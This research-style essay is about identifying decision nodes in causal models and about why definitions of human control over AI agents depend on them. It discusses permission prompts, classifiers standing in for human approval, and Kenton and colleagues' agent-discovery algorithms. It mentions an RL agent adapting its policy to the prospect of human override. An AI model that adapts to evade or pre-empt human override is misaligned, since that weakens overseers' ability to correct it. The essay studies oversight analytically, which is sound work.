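# Identifying Decision Nodes in Causal Models, and Why Definitions of Human Control Depend on Them

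## What is a decision node, and why does a definition of human control need one?

A decision node is a variable in a causal model that represents an agent's choice. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. For the other variables, such as the weather or the state of a disk, the modeller specifies a rule that determines each variable from its causes. For a decision node, the modeller leaves the rule open, and the agent chooses it by considering the consequences. Decision analysts have drawn diagrams with such nodes for decades. More recently, AI safety researchers have used them to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do, and the same diagrams can express what it means for a person to control an AI system. Both uses depend on correctly identifying which variables are decisions.

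### The approval case

Suppose that an AI system proposes actions on a computer, a person approves or rejects each one, and a machine executes the approved actions. This arrangement is common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products had approval of individual operations as of April 2026. On the research platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, coding agents help scientists run computations. By default, an agent may edit files inside the user's project, but it needs approval to submit a job or change files elsewhere.

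A natural control requirement for such a system is: nothing runs unless the person approves. It looks easy to check, but an auditor with a complete log of the machine could not check it yet. The log contains a recorded command, which is the value that the machine receives and treats as the person's instruction, and a "yes" can get there in several ways. Whether the requirement holds depends on which variable the auditor takes to be the approval:

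| How the "yes" arose | Approval means the recorded command | Approval means a click by the person in this run | Approval means a click or a standing rule by the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person read the proposal and clicked | holds | holds | holds |
| The person set a rule last month that lets all such commands through | holds | fails | holds |
| An automated check passed the proposal, under a default that the person never touched | holds | fails | fails |

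All of these rows occur in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, nearly half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Since August 14, new sessions on several plans start in a mode where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews each action in place of the person, unless the user has chosen another default. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the person. So two adjacent entries in one log can both record permission even though it came from different sources. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that both Claude and OpenAI's Codex prompted the user by default and also appeared to use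 automated reviewers.

Even the clicks in the first column are hard to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. To test how closely people look at them, Anthropic swapped one prompt partway through a coding session for a plainly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the rate may well differ elsewhere. But some 900 people approved a command that they would presumably have refused had they read it, so it is hard to say whether their clicks, though their own, were decisions about that command.

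The classifier may still be the safer reviewer, but safety and control are separate properties. The requirement named a person, so it was about control. To make it precise, we need a language for describing how variables depend on one another and on people's choices.

### Structural causal models and interventions

That language starts from the structural causal model, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the model as a set of variables to explain, one background noise term for each, a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and its noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. All the randomness comes from the noise terms, so once they have values, the functions determine every other variable.

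For the approval case, let S be the state of the computer, A the action that the AI proposes, H the person's answer, C the recorded command, X what the machine executes, and Y the outcome. One possible model is:

- S = ε₀
- A = f(S, ε₁)
- H = g(A, ε₂)
- C = H
- X = A if C is "yes", and nothing otherwise
- Y = k(S, X, ε₃)

The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: S → A → H → C → X → Y, plus A → X and S → Y. One candidate translation of the requirement is "for every value of the noise, X = nothing unless H = yes". Another replaces H with C. Both are true in this model because C copies H.

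The two versions of the requirement can give different results under intervention. A hard intervention, written do(C = yes), replaces the equation for C with the constant "yes" and leaves all other equations alone. The machine then runs every proposal. The version with C still holds, trivially, but the version with H fails whenever the person answers no. Somebody who tampers with the message between the person and the machine so that it always reads "yes" performs this intervention.

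A soft intervention replaces the function that determines a variable with another function, without necessarily fixing the variable's value. Everitt and colleagues let the new function use only the variable's existing causes and noise. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also allows new causes. The approval case needs this wider definition because handing approvals to a classifier replaces "C = H" with "C = the classifier's verdict on A", which removes the arrow from H to C and adds one from A to C.

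We may not be able to tell from logs alone which of these equations holds. If the person and the classifier agreed on every proposal last month, "C copies the person" and "C copies the classifier" fit the data equally well. To find out which is true, somebody has to change the person's answer and see whether the recorded command changes too.

### Decision, utility and chance nodes

In the model above, g is just an equation, so the person responds to proposals by a rule that the modeller has supplied, as a thermostat responds to temperature. To represent the answer as a choice, the modeller turns the graph into a causal influence diagram by sorting the variables into three types: decision nodes, which an agent chooses; utility nodes, which the agent values for their own sake; and chance nodes, which are the rest. By convention, these are drawn as squares, diamonds and circles, respectively.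 In Everitt and colleagues' definition, utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. When there are several agents, each decision and utility node is also labelled with the agent it belongs to. The general term for these labelled graphs is game graph.

Arrows into a decision node are called information links, and they show what the agent knows when it chooses. In the approval case, an arrow from A to H means the person sees the proposal, and the lack of an arrow from S to H means the person learns about the state of the computer only through the proposal. This matters a good deal if the AI can word its proposals as it likes.

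In older influence diagrams, arrows between ordinary variables did not have to be causal. Some could record only correlations, and the diagram could still help someone choose well. Everitt and colleagues add the assumption that these arrows are causal. Without it, the interventions above would have no definite meaning in the diagram.

A decision node has no assigned function until an agent selects one. This function, called a decision rule, maps the available information (and perhaps some private randomness) to a choice. An agent's decision rules together make up its policy. Adding a policy to a single-agent influence diagram supplies the missing functions and yields an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can compute probabilities and the effects of interventions as before. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the agent's utility variables.

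With two or more agents, one agent's optimal decision rule usually depends on the others' rules. A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected utility given everyone else's policies, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are all best responses to each other. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, knows which, and chooses whether to go to university. A firm sees only the worker's education and chooses whether to offer a job. The job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, loses 1 by turning a hard worker away, and otherwise gets 0.

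Suppose the two temperaments are equally likely and, at first, only hard-working people go to university. The firm's best response is to hire only graduates, which earns it 3 half of the time and 0 the other half, or 1.5 on average. But under that rule a lazy worker gets 5 − 2 = 3 by studying and 0 by staying at home, so the worker's best response is now to study regardless of temperament. The firm's average falls to 0.5 (half of 3 minus half of 2). Turning everybody away would earn it −0.5, so it keeps its rule. Neither side can now do better by changing its rule alone, so the pair of rules is an equilibrium.

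### The modeller's declaration

The modeller declares which variables are decision nodes, and the mathematics takes them as input rather than finding them. This is still the usual practice. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which asks whether training can make an AI system report what it knows, states its problem using causal influence diagrams whose definition includes the decision variables. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) propose a new class of models for economics and computing, and they also start by dividing the variables into states, decisions and utilities.

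Benthall and Lujan's opening example gives some idea of how much judgement goes into that step. A consumer lives for two periods, and the model includes how much they spend now, save, and spend later. Only one of these amounts is a free choice, because spending now determines saving, and the best plan in the second period is to spend whatever is left, since there is nothing more to save for. Benthall and Lujan label spending as the decision and saving as a state. One could presumably swap the labels and get an equivalent model, since either amount fixes the other, so the choice of label is harmless here.

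It often isn't harmless. Suppose the modeller in the job market example has data only from the early period, when only the hard-working had studied, and so declares education a chance node with the observed pattern as a fixed probability. The firm is now the only agent in the diagram, and its optimal policy is to hire graduates, for an average of 1.5. When the firm adopts this policy, workers adapt and it earns 0.5. The mistaken diagram also implies that a test of temperament would be worthless to the firm, since education already reveals who is hard-working. In the real situation, the test would bring the firm back to 1.5, so it is worth 1 per applicant. The modeller had the right arrows and data, and erred only in drawing education as a chance node (a circle) instead of a decision node (a square).

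An error in one label spreads like this because the labels determine which rules the analyst solves for again when something changes, which rules stay fixed, and whose goals enter the calculation. Predictions, estimates of the value of information, and claims about incentives all depend on this calculation.

The problem also arises in the analysis of AI systems. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that "often the causal model is just assumed by the modeler". Their example comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. In an actor-critic design, one component (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) uses those estimates to pick an action. The action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The critic's own objective is accuracy, so its score falls as the squared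 gap between its estimate and the actual reward grows.

Drawing this with the critic as the only agent seems reasonable, since the actor just does as the critic advises, but it gives a wrong result about the system's incentives. A standard test for whether an agent has an incentive to control a variable is whether the variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. In the one-agent diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on such a path, so by this test the system is not trying to influence either of them. In fact, the system is trained to get reward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised the case in 2019 as a reason to distrust this kind of incentive analysis altogether. Kenton and colleagues attribute the error to the diagram. If the actor is marked as a second agent, the single-agent test doesn't apply, and a coarser diagram of the system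 as one agent gives the expected answer. This defends the test, but it also means the test is only as reliable as the labelling of agents, which a competent person could easily get wrong in this case.

In a model of human control, the labels can be wrong in two ways. The modeller may mark the recorded command C as the person's decision when a classifier is producing it. A proof that "the AI cannot act without the person's decision" is then a proof about the classifier, and the same error affects formal definitions of control, because they take the person's decision as an input. The modeller may also treat the person's answer H as a chance node, with its probability fixed at last quarter's approval rate. This makes the person part of the environment, so the model predicts the same approvals however much the consequences of approving change, even where a real person would become more careful.

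This raises two questions. The first is whether anyone can test the label "decision node". In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask how we know that an influence diagram accurately models a training setup. They start from the job-market kind of adaptation: an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They turn that idea into an experiment by giving each variable's rule a variable of its own, called a mechanism variable. The second question is what a specification of human control must do when the test shows that the variable a machine treats as the person's approval is somebody else's decision, or nobody's.

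## What experiment distinguishes a decision from an ordinary variable?

The experiment is to change what a variable leads to, let everyone involved find out, and see whether the rule that produces the variable changes too. It rests on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt in this way, which they proposed in 2022 and published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits the definition, because it would pick another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, even though it stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug would. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would run past it.

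### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' simplest worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position (X) is the side it chose with probability p and the other side with probability 1 − p. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise. The causal graph is D → X → U.

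The mouse keeps its footing with probability p = 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that goes right finds the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Going left gives a chance of 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

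Now the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1 and gives the mouse time to find out. The two figures swap, and the mouse starts going left. The mouse passes the adaptation test because it changed its rule for choosing when the experimenter changed only how a position leads to cheese, which is downstream of the choice. A clockwork toy that always rolls right would have had the same record as the mouse until now, but it would keep rolling right and reach the cheese only 30% of the time.

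| p (goes where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.5 | any value | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |

The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice flips only when one of the two factors changes sign. This makes negative results hard to interpret. If the experimenter moves q from 0.9 to 0.6, a perfectly rational mouse keeps going right, and an experimenter who stopped there would mistake it for the clockwork toy. At p = 0.5 the ice makes the choice irrelevant, so the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese's location. It might still switch arbitrarily, but Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents break ties in a fixed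 order. A failure to adapt therefore counts against agency only if an agent would have had a reason to adapt. To judge that, the experimenter needs some idea of what the agent wants, because a mouse that cares about warmth and not cheese would fail every test in the table.

Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause almost as much trouble. At p = 0.51 and q = 0.9, going right succeeds 50.8% of the time and going left 49.2%. Detecting that difference with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the usual standards, would take about 15,000 tries in each direction, compared with about 20 at p = 0.75. A similar problem is well known in ordinary causal discovery, which infers causal graphs from data. In *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a variable that affects another directly while a hidden common cause pushes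 the association the other way. If the two influences cancel, the variables look unrelated. Soares and colleagues point out that no finite sample can distinguish exact cancellation from near cancellation, so the problem remains even if, as researchers commonly reply, exact cancellation has probability zero. An experimenter with the mouse is better placed because they can salt the ice and try again.

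### Giving each rule a variable of its own

In an ordinary structural causal model, p, q and the mouse's rule are buried inside the functions, and an arrow can only point to a variable. To draw "the rule responds to q", one has to turn the rule and q into variables. Kenton and colleagues do this with a mechanised structural causal model, which has equal numbers of object-level and mechanism variables. The object-level variables describe what happens in one run: here, D, X and U. Each of them has exactly one mechanism variable as a direct cause, written with a tilde, which fixes how it depends on its object-level causes. For the mouse:

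- X̃ is p, and Ũ is q
- D̃ is the decision rule: "right" if (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is positive, "left" if it is negative
- D is whatever D̃ prescribes
- X equals D with probability X̃, and the opposite side otherwise
- U is 1 if X is the side with the cheese, which is the right side with probability Ũ

The graph therefore has arrows between object-level variables (D → X → U), an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and arrows between mechanisms. The adaptation test checks for arrows between mechanisms, which in this example are X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. These run in the opposite direction to the object-level arrows, because the rule for finding cheese affects the rule for choosing, even though the choice itself affects the cheese. Kenton and colleagues connect this to Scott Garrabrant's idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past. No influence literally travels back in time,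 since the mouse's information about q comes from earlier runs.

Arrows between mechanisms are allowed to form a loop, unlike object-level arrows. In the job market described earlier, the worker's rule and the firm's rule each have an arrow to the other. A loop of equations can have no solution, one solution or several. When the two temperaments are equally likely, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium in the job market, which give the worker an average utility of 5, 4 or 3.5. They let a query have a set of answers. Kenton and colleagues instead assume that the equations have exactly one solution under every intervention. This keeps the test simple, because "the rule after the change" then refers to a single rule. Without this assumption, a rule might change because the players had moved from one equilibrium to another, even though the intervention gave them no reason to.

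### Who knows about the change

The mouse went left because it could learn that the cheese had moved. If the experimenter had moved the cheese once without the mouse's knowledge, both the mouse and the toy would have gone right as usual. The test must therefore distinguish two kinds of intervention. A mechanism intervention changes how a variable comes about, in a way that any decision-maker can learn of and adapt to. An object-level intervention sets a variable in a single run, after all the rules are fixed.

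Kenton and colleagues make this concrete by having the experimenter put the mouse on the ice repeatedly. The mouse can adjust its rule using only what happened in previous runs. A mechanism intervention applies to every run. To measure the mouse's rule, the experimenter waits until the mouse has stopped learning and records many choices (strictly speaking, infinitely many). An object-level intervention applies to one run after the learning is over. For example, the experimenter might pick the mouse up and put it on the left.

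The two interventions can have very different effects even when they change the same thing. Hammond and colleagues consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery before it settles on a hiring rule, a degree gives it no information, so its best rule is to hire everybody, and the worker's average utility is 4.25. If the lottery were secret and the firm kept hiring only graduates, the worker's average utility would be 1.75 under the same payoffs, because the half who lost the lottery would get no job. Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference depends on what agents know when they choose their rules, not on the order of moves in the game.

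When Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a dangerous command, it made an object-level intervention, because the swap affected a single proposal and came without warning. The swap showed that the testers' existing rule depended little on what a proposal contained. It couldn't show whether they would adopt a stricter rule after learning that, say, the computer could no longer undo approved commands. To run the adaptation test on approvals, an experimenter would make such a change permanent, tell the users, and check whether they approved fewer commands. People who click through prompts today might well pass, since a low-effort rule can be a reasonable response to low stakes.

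### Deriving the mechanisms from repeated runs

So far the modeller has simply announced which variables are mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues show in an appendix how the division can come out of the repetition itself. They use a bandit algorithm, which is a program that repeatedly chooses among options (called arms, after the levers on slot machines) and receives a reward each time. X is now the arm and U the reward. The derivation goes as follows:

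1. Draw two runs side by side, X¹ → U¹ and X² → U², and give every variable a mechanism.
2. Add arrows from X¹ and U¹ to X̃², because the program's policy in the second run depends on which arm it tried first and what it received.
3. Remove X¹ and U¹ from the graph but keep their influence. The path from Ũ¹ through U¹ to X̃² becomes a direct arrow, Ũ¹ → X̃².
4. Merge the mechanisms of the two runs. Observing the merged X̃ means observing the policy in the second run, while intervening on it means setting the policy in both runs. The merged graph contains the arrow Ũ → X̃.

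This is the arrow that the adaptation test looks for, so the arm is a decision and the reward is its purpose. Suppose a simple program picks one of two arms at random in the first run, then keeps that arm if it gave a reward and switches if it didn't. If arm A always gives a reward and arm B never does, the program picks A in the second run. Swapping the rewards in both runs, which is the mechanism intervention, makes it pick B instead. If the rewards are swapped only in the second run, it still picks A and gets nothing. The arrow between mechanisms therefore summarizes ordinary arrows from one run to the next.

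Ryan Carey, another researcher who works on causal models of incentives, raised a more basic objection in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary for the AI Alignment Forum. He argued that the test works well once somebody has sorted the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, but that a physical system doesn't come with its variables already sorted. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant that joins a battle internally represents the goal of protecting its queen. He thought such questions might have no objectively right answer, and that the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to do it. Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the formalism needs the division and pointed to the bandit derivation as a natural way to get it from the object-level variables of a repeated game.

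Everitt's reply seems right for systems that run repeatedly, such as a program in a simulator or a person answering permission prompts all day, though someone still has to say where one run ends and the next begins. It helps less with a choice a person makes only once, such as whether to deploy a system. We then have to imagine the repetitions, or tell the person that the consequences have changed and ask what they would do. Kenton and colleagues note that people are convenient subjects for this because we can explain the change to them in plain language.

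### Older definitions of an agent

The idea behind the test is older than the mathematics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we predict a system's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby helped to found in the mid-twentieth century, characterises an agent as something whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues describe their proposal as either an alternative to these two ideas or an elaboration of them, depending on how the ideas are interpreted. The proposal adds an experiment that tests whether a particular variable is a decision. Alex Flint made a related suggestion, that one should be able to redirect an agent towards a different target. Kenton and colleagues point out that intervening on almost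 any variable in a causal graph changes the outcome, so it is unclear how redirection could single out the decisions.

The closest formal rival comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They start from two ways of describing a system. As a device, it is a mapping from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it is something that pursues a goal, usually making the best available move but sometimes another one. Each description assigns a probability to the behaviour that an observer has seen. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

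P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Kenton and colleagues call this a compression-based definition because a short description corresponds to a high probability. By this definition, a system is an agent if a goal summarises its behaviour more briefly than a list of reactions does.

Orseau and colleagues test their method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions are tables that give a move for each combination of the cell in front and the last move. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are over 10¹⁴ deterministic tables. There are only four agent descriptions, each with a different balloon as the goal. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds are more than 200 million to one in favour of the device description. When it goes straight to the magenta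 balloon, they are about 940 to one in favour of the agent description. The method still classifies the triangle as an agent when it takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. For a random walk, which neither description predicts well, the probability of a device is 0.92.

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this definition. First, it fails in small worlds because if a system only ever makes a binary choice, its behaviour already has a very short description, which a goal can't shorten. Second, the method uses only what the system actually does, so it may wrongly classify something accidentally optimal, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent.

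Orseau and colleagues' formulas support the complaint about small worlds. The mouse is always in the same situation and has two moves. It can be described as a device that goes right with some unknown fixed probability, or as an agent that wants cheese and errs with some unknown fixed probability. In both cases, all values of the unknown probability are equally likely beforehand. If q stays at 0.9, both descriptions assign the same probability to any sequence of moves (1/21 for twenty moves to the right), so the odds between them stay even however long we watch.

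But the same formulas can distinguish an agent from a device if somebody moves the cheese. Suppose the mouse goes right ten times while q = 0.9, and then left ten times after q has changed to 0.1 (ignoring the time it takes to learn). The agent description still gives these moves a probability of 1/21, because every move was the best one. The device description treats them as tosses of an unknown coin that landed ten heads and then ten tails, which makes them 184,756 times less likely. For the clockwork toy, which keeps going right, the odds favour the device by the same factor. So the compression method can use the results of the adaptation experiment, although the definition doesn't require the experiment. The verdict also depends on which devices the observer considers. If a device's input includes where the cheese usually is, the odds that the mouse is an agent drop to about six to one.

 

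The rock is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Orseau and colleagues treat a falling stone as a device because Newton's laws predict its path more easily than a wish to reach the ground does. A rock sitting in a pipe behaves even more simply, so it is another small world in which compression gives no clear result. For the method to misclassify a system, the system would need complicated behaviour that suits some goal by luck, which must be rare. When we find complicated behaviour that suits a goal, evolution, training or a designer has usually selected it. AlphaGo's policy network, for instance, maps Go positions to moves by a fixed function, and Orseau and colleagues observe that "it wants to win" describes it far more simply than its list of weights does.

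They also intend the verdict to be relative to an observer. One of their triangles heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The method classifies the triangle as an agent only if the agent descriptions allow for a change of goal. Otherwise, the device description fits better. This is a weakness for anyone who wants a single answer, but the method needs only observed behaviour. An auditor could therefore apply it to last year's logs without being able to intervene, which the adaptation test requires.

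### Why decisions break the independence of mechanisms

The statistician Philip Dawid had already used mechanism variables in 2002, under the name "parameter variables". He acknowledged that there could be links between them but did not study any. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), Dawid judges that the cleanest causal graphs have extra nodes for interventions, and that these nodes are not random. They can naturally be read as settings that an experimenter chooses and that nothing inside the system affects. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) likewise begins with a graph that has no links between mechanisms, then adds links into the decision rules to represent assumptions about how agents choose.

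Leaving the links out means assuming that causal mechanisms are independent, an assumption that much of causal machine learning relies on. Mechanisms are independent if changing one doesn't change the others and if you can't learn anything about the others by knowing one. The standard example is altitude and temperature. Countries differ in altitude, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way everywhere because the relation is a physical law. A researcher can therefore estimate the relation in one country and use it in another.

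A decision violates both parts. When the experimenter changes q, the mouse's rule changes. Someone who knows that p = 0.75 and sees a well-adapted mouse go right can also infer that q is above 0.5 without looking at the cheese.

Suppose that everybody in the job market example goes to university, so the firm can't tell the workers apart. With the payoffs given earlier, the firm does better by hiring only if more than a third of the workers are hard-working. A researcher who estimated the hiring rule in a country where half are hard-working would find that the firm hires graduates. In a country where only a quarter are, the firm would turn graduates away. Unlike the law of temperature, the hiring rule doesn't carry over from one country to the other, because the firm chose it based on the share of hard-working workers it expected.

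Kenton and colleagues conclude that the independence assumption fails for any agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that matters to such a rule. They expect this to cause problems in sociological data and in data from reinforcement learning systems during training. But such failures are useful evidence for identifying decisions, because the adaptation test detects them.

A variable whose mechanism responds to changes in another mechanism is not necessarily a decision. For example, a forecasting model that a company refits every month changes when its customers' behaviour changes, but not because of anything the forecasts cause. To tell such a case from a decision, the experimenter has to cut the variable off from its effects and check whether its mechanism still responds. Kenton and colleagues build this check into their definition of a terminal edge, the kind of link between mechanisms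 that marks a decision.

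## How are decisions, goals and agents read off from the experiments?

To find the terminal edges, the experimenter first has to find all the arrows between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues do this by leave-one-out discovery. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter sets every other variable to a fixed value and varies W. If V responds under at least one setting of the other variables, the experimenter adds the arrow W → V to the graph.

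Fixing the other variables separates direct causes from indirect ones. The mouse's choice (D) affects its chance of finding the cheese (U), but only through its position (X). If the experimenter puts the mouse on the right-hand square whatever it chose, the choice no longer affects that chance, so the graph has no arrow D → U. The procedure also works in graphs with loops, which mechanisms can form.

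### How many experiments this takes

With n binary variables, there are n(n − 1) possible arrows, and the other n − 2 variables have 2ⁿ⁻² settings at which to test each one. Many of these tests share experiments. The experimenter needs to observe each variable under every setting of the other n − 1, which takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ experiments. That is 12 for three variables, 192 for six, 5,120 for ten and about 10.5 million for twenty.

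An experimenter can confirm an arrow as soon as V responds, but must try every setting to rule one out, because V can fail to respond at some settings even when the arrow exists, as happens with the ice at p = 0.5.

Mechanisms increase the number of experiments further, since they usually have more than two values. Even if we allow only deterministic mechanisms, the mouse's position can depend on its choice in four ways (same side, opposite side, always left, always right), and finding cheese can also depend on position in four ways. The six variables of the mouse example then need 640 experiments. Most of these are unnecessary, because object-level interventions happen after the rules are fixed and can't affect them. Finding out how the mouse's rule responds to the other two mechanisms takes only 16 experiments, though the mouse has to relearn its rule in each.

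When a commenter on Kenton and colleagues' AI Alignment Forum summary asked about the procedure's running time, Zachary Kenton guessed that it grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he hadn't considered it in great detail. The number of possible arrows does grow that way, but the procedure as written also goes through every setting of the remaining variables, so its worst-case running time grows exponentially. Kenton and colleagues note in the paper that faster discovery algorithms exist, especially for the object-level part of the graph, which has no loops. These algorithms usually need extra assumptions.

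### Terminal edges

Once the experimenter has the arrows between mechanisms, the next step is to cut variables off from their effects. Kenton and colleagues do this with a structural mechanism intervention, which changes the mechanism of a variable V so that V no longer depends on its object-level causes:

Pr(V | causes of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ))

In the mouse example, one such intervention is to make the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on either side with equal probability, whatever it chooses. Another is to build a chute that always delivers it to the right. Both changes apply to every run, so the mouse can learn that its choice no longer affects where it ends up.

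An arrow W̃ → Ṽ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- The value condition: Ṽ still responds to W̃ in some experiment where structural mechanism interventions have cut off everything that W directly affects. The agent then cares about W itself, and not just about what W leads to.
- The purpose condition: Ṽ never responds to W̃ when structural mechanism interventions have cut off everything that V directly affects. The rule for V then adapts because of what V does.

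The arrow from the cheese's placement to the mouse's rule, Ũ → D̃, meets both conditions. U has no effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to the cheese's placement. To check the purpose condition, the experimenter installs the chute. The mouse now ends up on the right whichever way it chooses, so it has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves, even though its chances of getting the cheese change.

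The arrow from slipperiness to the rule, X̃ → D̃, fails the value condition because the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to be on either side, all positions are equally good and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice.

The forecasting model that a company refits every month fails the purpose condition, because the refitting program would still track customers' behaviour if the company stopped acting on the forecasts. (This assumes that the causal model has no variable for the forecast's accuracy.) Kenton and colleagues' plain-language summary describes terminal edges roughly, by the value condition alone, so a reader who applied it literally could mistake the forecast for a decision.

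Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 puts these steps together:

1. Run leave-one-out discovery on the object-level and mechanism variables together.
2. Check that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism as a direct cause and that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. Otherwise, stop with an error.
3. For each arrow between mechanisms, test the value condition and mark the arrow as terminal if it holds.
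4. Test the purpose condition on the marked arrows, and remove the mark wherever it fails.

The check in step 2 excludes some behaviour that we would expect from people. In a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objected that agents capable of reflection can switch policy in response to a single event, which requires arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms. For example, a person might approve forty commands without reading them, see the next one delete a folder, and read everything from then on. If the modeller treats all the commands as one run, Algorithm 1 returns an error. The modeller would have to treat each command as a separate run, so that the person's policy changes between runs.

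### From terminal edges to agents

Algorithm 2 turns the labelled arrows into a game graph. For each terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ, it labels V a decision and W a utility. All other variables become chance nodes, and the object-level arrows stay as they are. The algorithm then groups the decisions and utilities whose mechanisms are connected by terminal edges, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and treats each group as one agent. In the mouse example, the only terminal edge is Ũ → D̃, so there is one agent with decision D and utility U. If no mechanism has an incoming arrow, there are no agents, and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

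Kenton and colleagues also work through a case with two decisions, using a setting that Langlois and Everitt studied in 2021. A reinforcement learning agent chooses an action at each step, but a person can override it. Both of the agent's decision rules have a terminal edge from the same utility, so Algorithm 2 assigns both decisions to one agent. The mechanised graph also has a non-terminal arrow from the overriding mechanism to the agent's first decision rule, because the best rule generally depends on how the person overrides. An experimenter would see this arrow if the agent adapts to the prospect of being overridden.

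Algorithm 2 can establish that two variables are decisions of the same agent, but it doesn't identify the agent. Somebody still has to find out whether the agent is a person, a program or a company.

### What the method assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct game graph under five assumptions. One of them concerns the links between decisions and utilities. It is stated using a graph with an arrow from each decision to every utility of the same agent that the decision affects by a path that avoids the agent's other utilities.

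| | Assumption | Its job in the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Each connected group in this drawing belongs to one agent, contains all that agent's decisions and utilities, and has at least one of each | Gives every decision something to respond to, and makes the groups match the agents |
| 2 | After any mechanism intervention, each agent plays a best response in every situation it might face | Ensures that agents learn of changes and adapt to them |
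| 3 | Agents break ties in a fixed order | Rules out switches that have no reason behind them |
| 4 | Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges | Rules out false positives |
| 5 | The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes by any deterministic function | Provides changes large enough to alter the best choice |

Assumption 5 is demanding, since a binary variable with three binary causes has 256 possible deterministic functions. An experimenter who could only reduce the probability that the cheese is on the right from very high to fairly high would violate it and miss the mouse's decision.

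By Theorem 1, if a system satisfies all five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers its true game graph. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds each decision D by constructing an experiment that must reveal it. By assumption 1, there is a path from D to one of the agent's utilities, U. By assumption 5, the experimenter can set every variable on the path equal to the one before it, so that U equals D, and remove D's effect on everything else. The agent then chooses D = 1, by assumption 2. When the experimenter reverses the function for U, the agent switches to D = 0, so there is an arrow Ũ → D̃.

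This arrow meets the value condition because the agent responds even when U has no effects. It meets the purpose condition because, when D has no effects, all rules give the same utility and the agent doesn't switch between them (assumption 3). So the arrow is terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels D a decision and U a utility.

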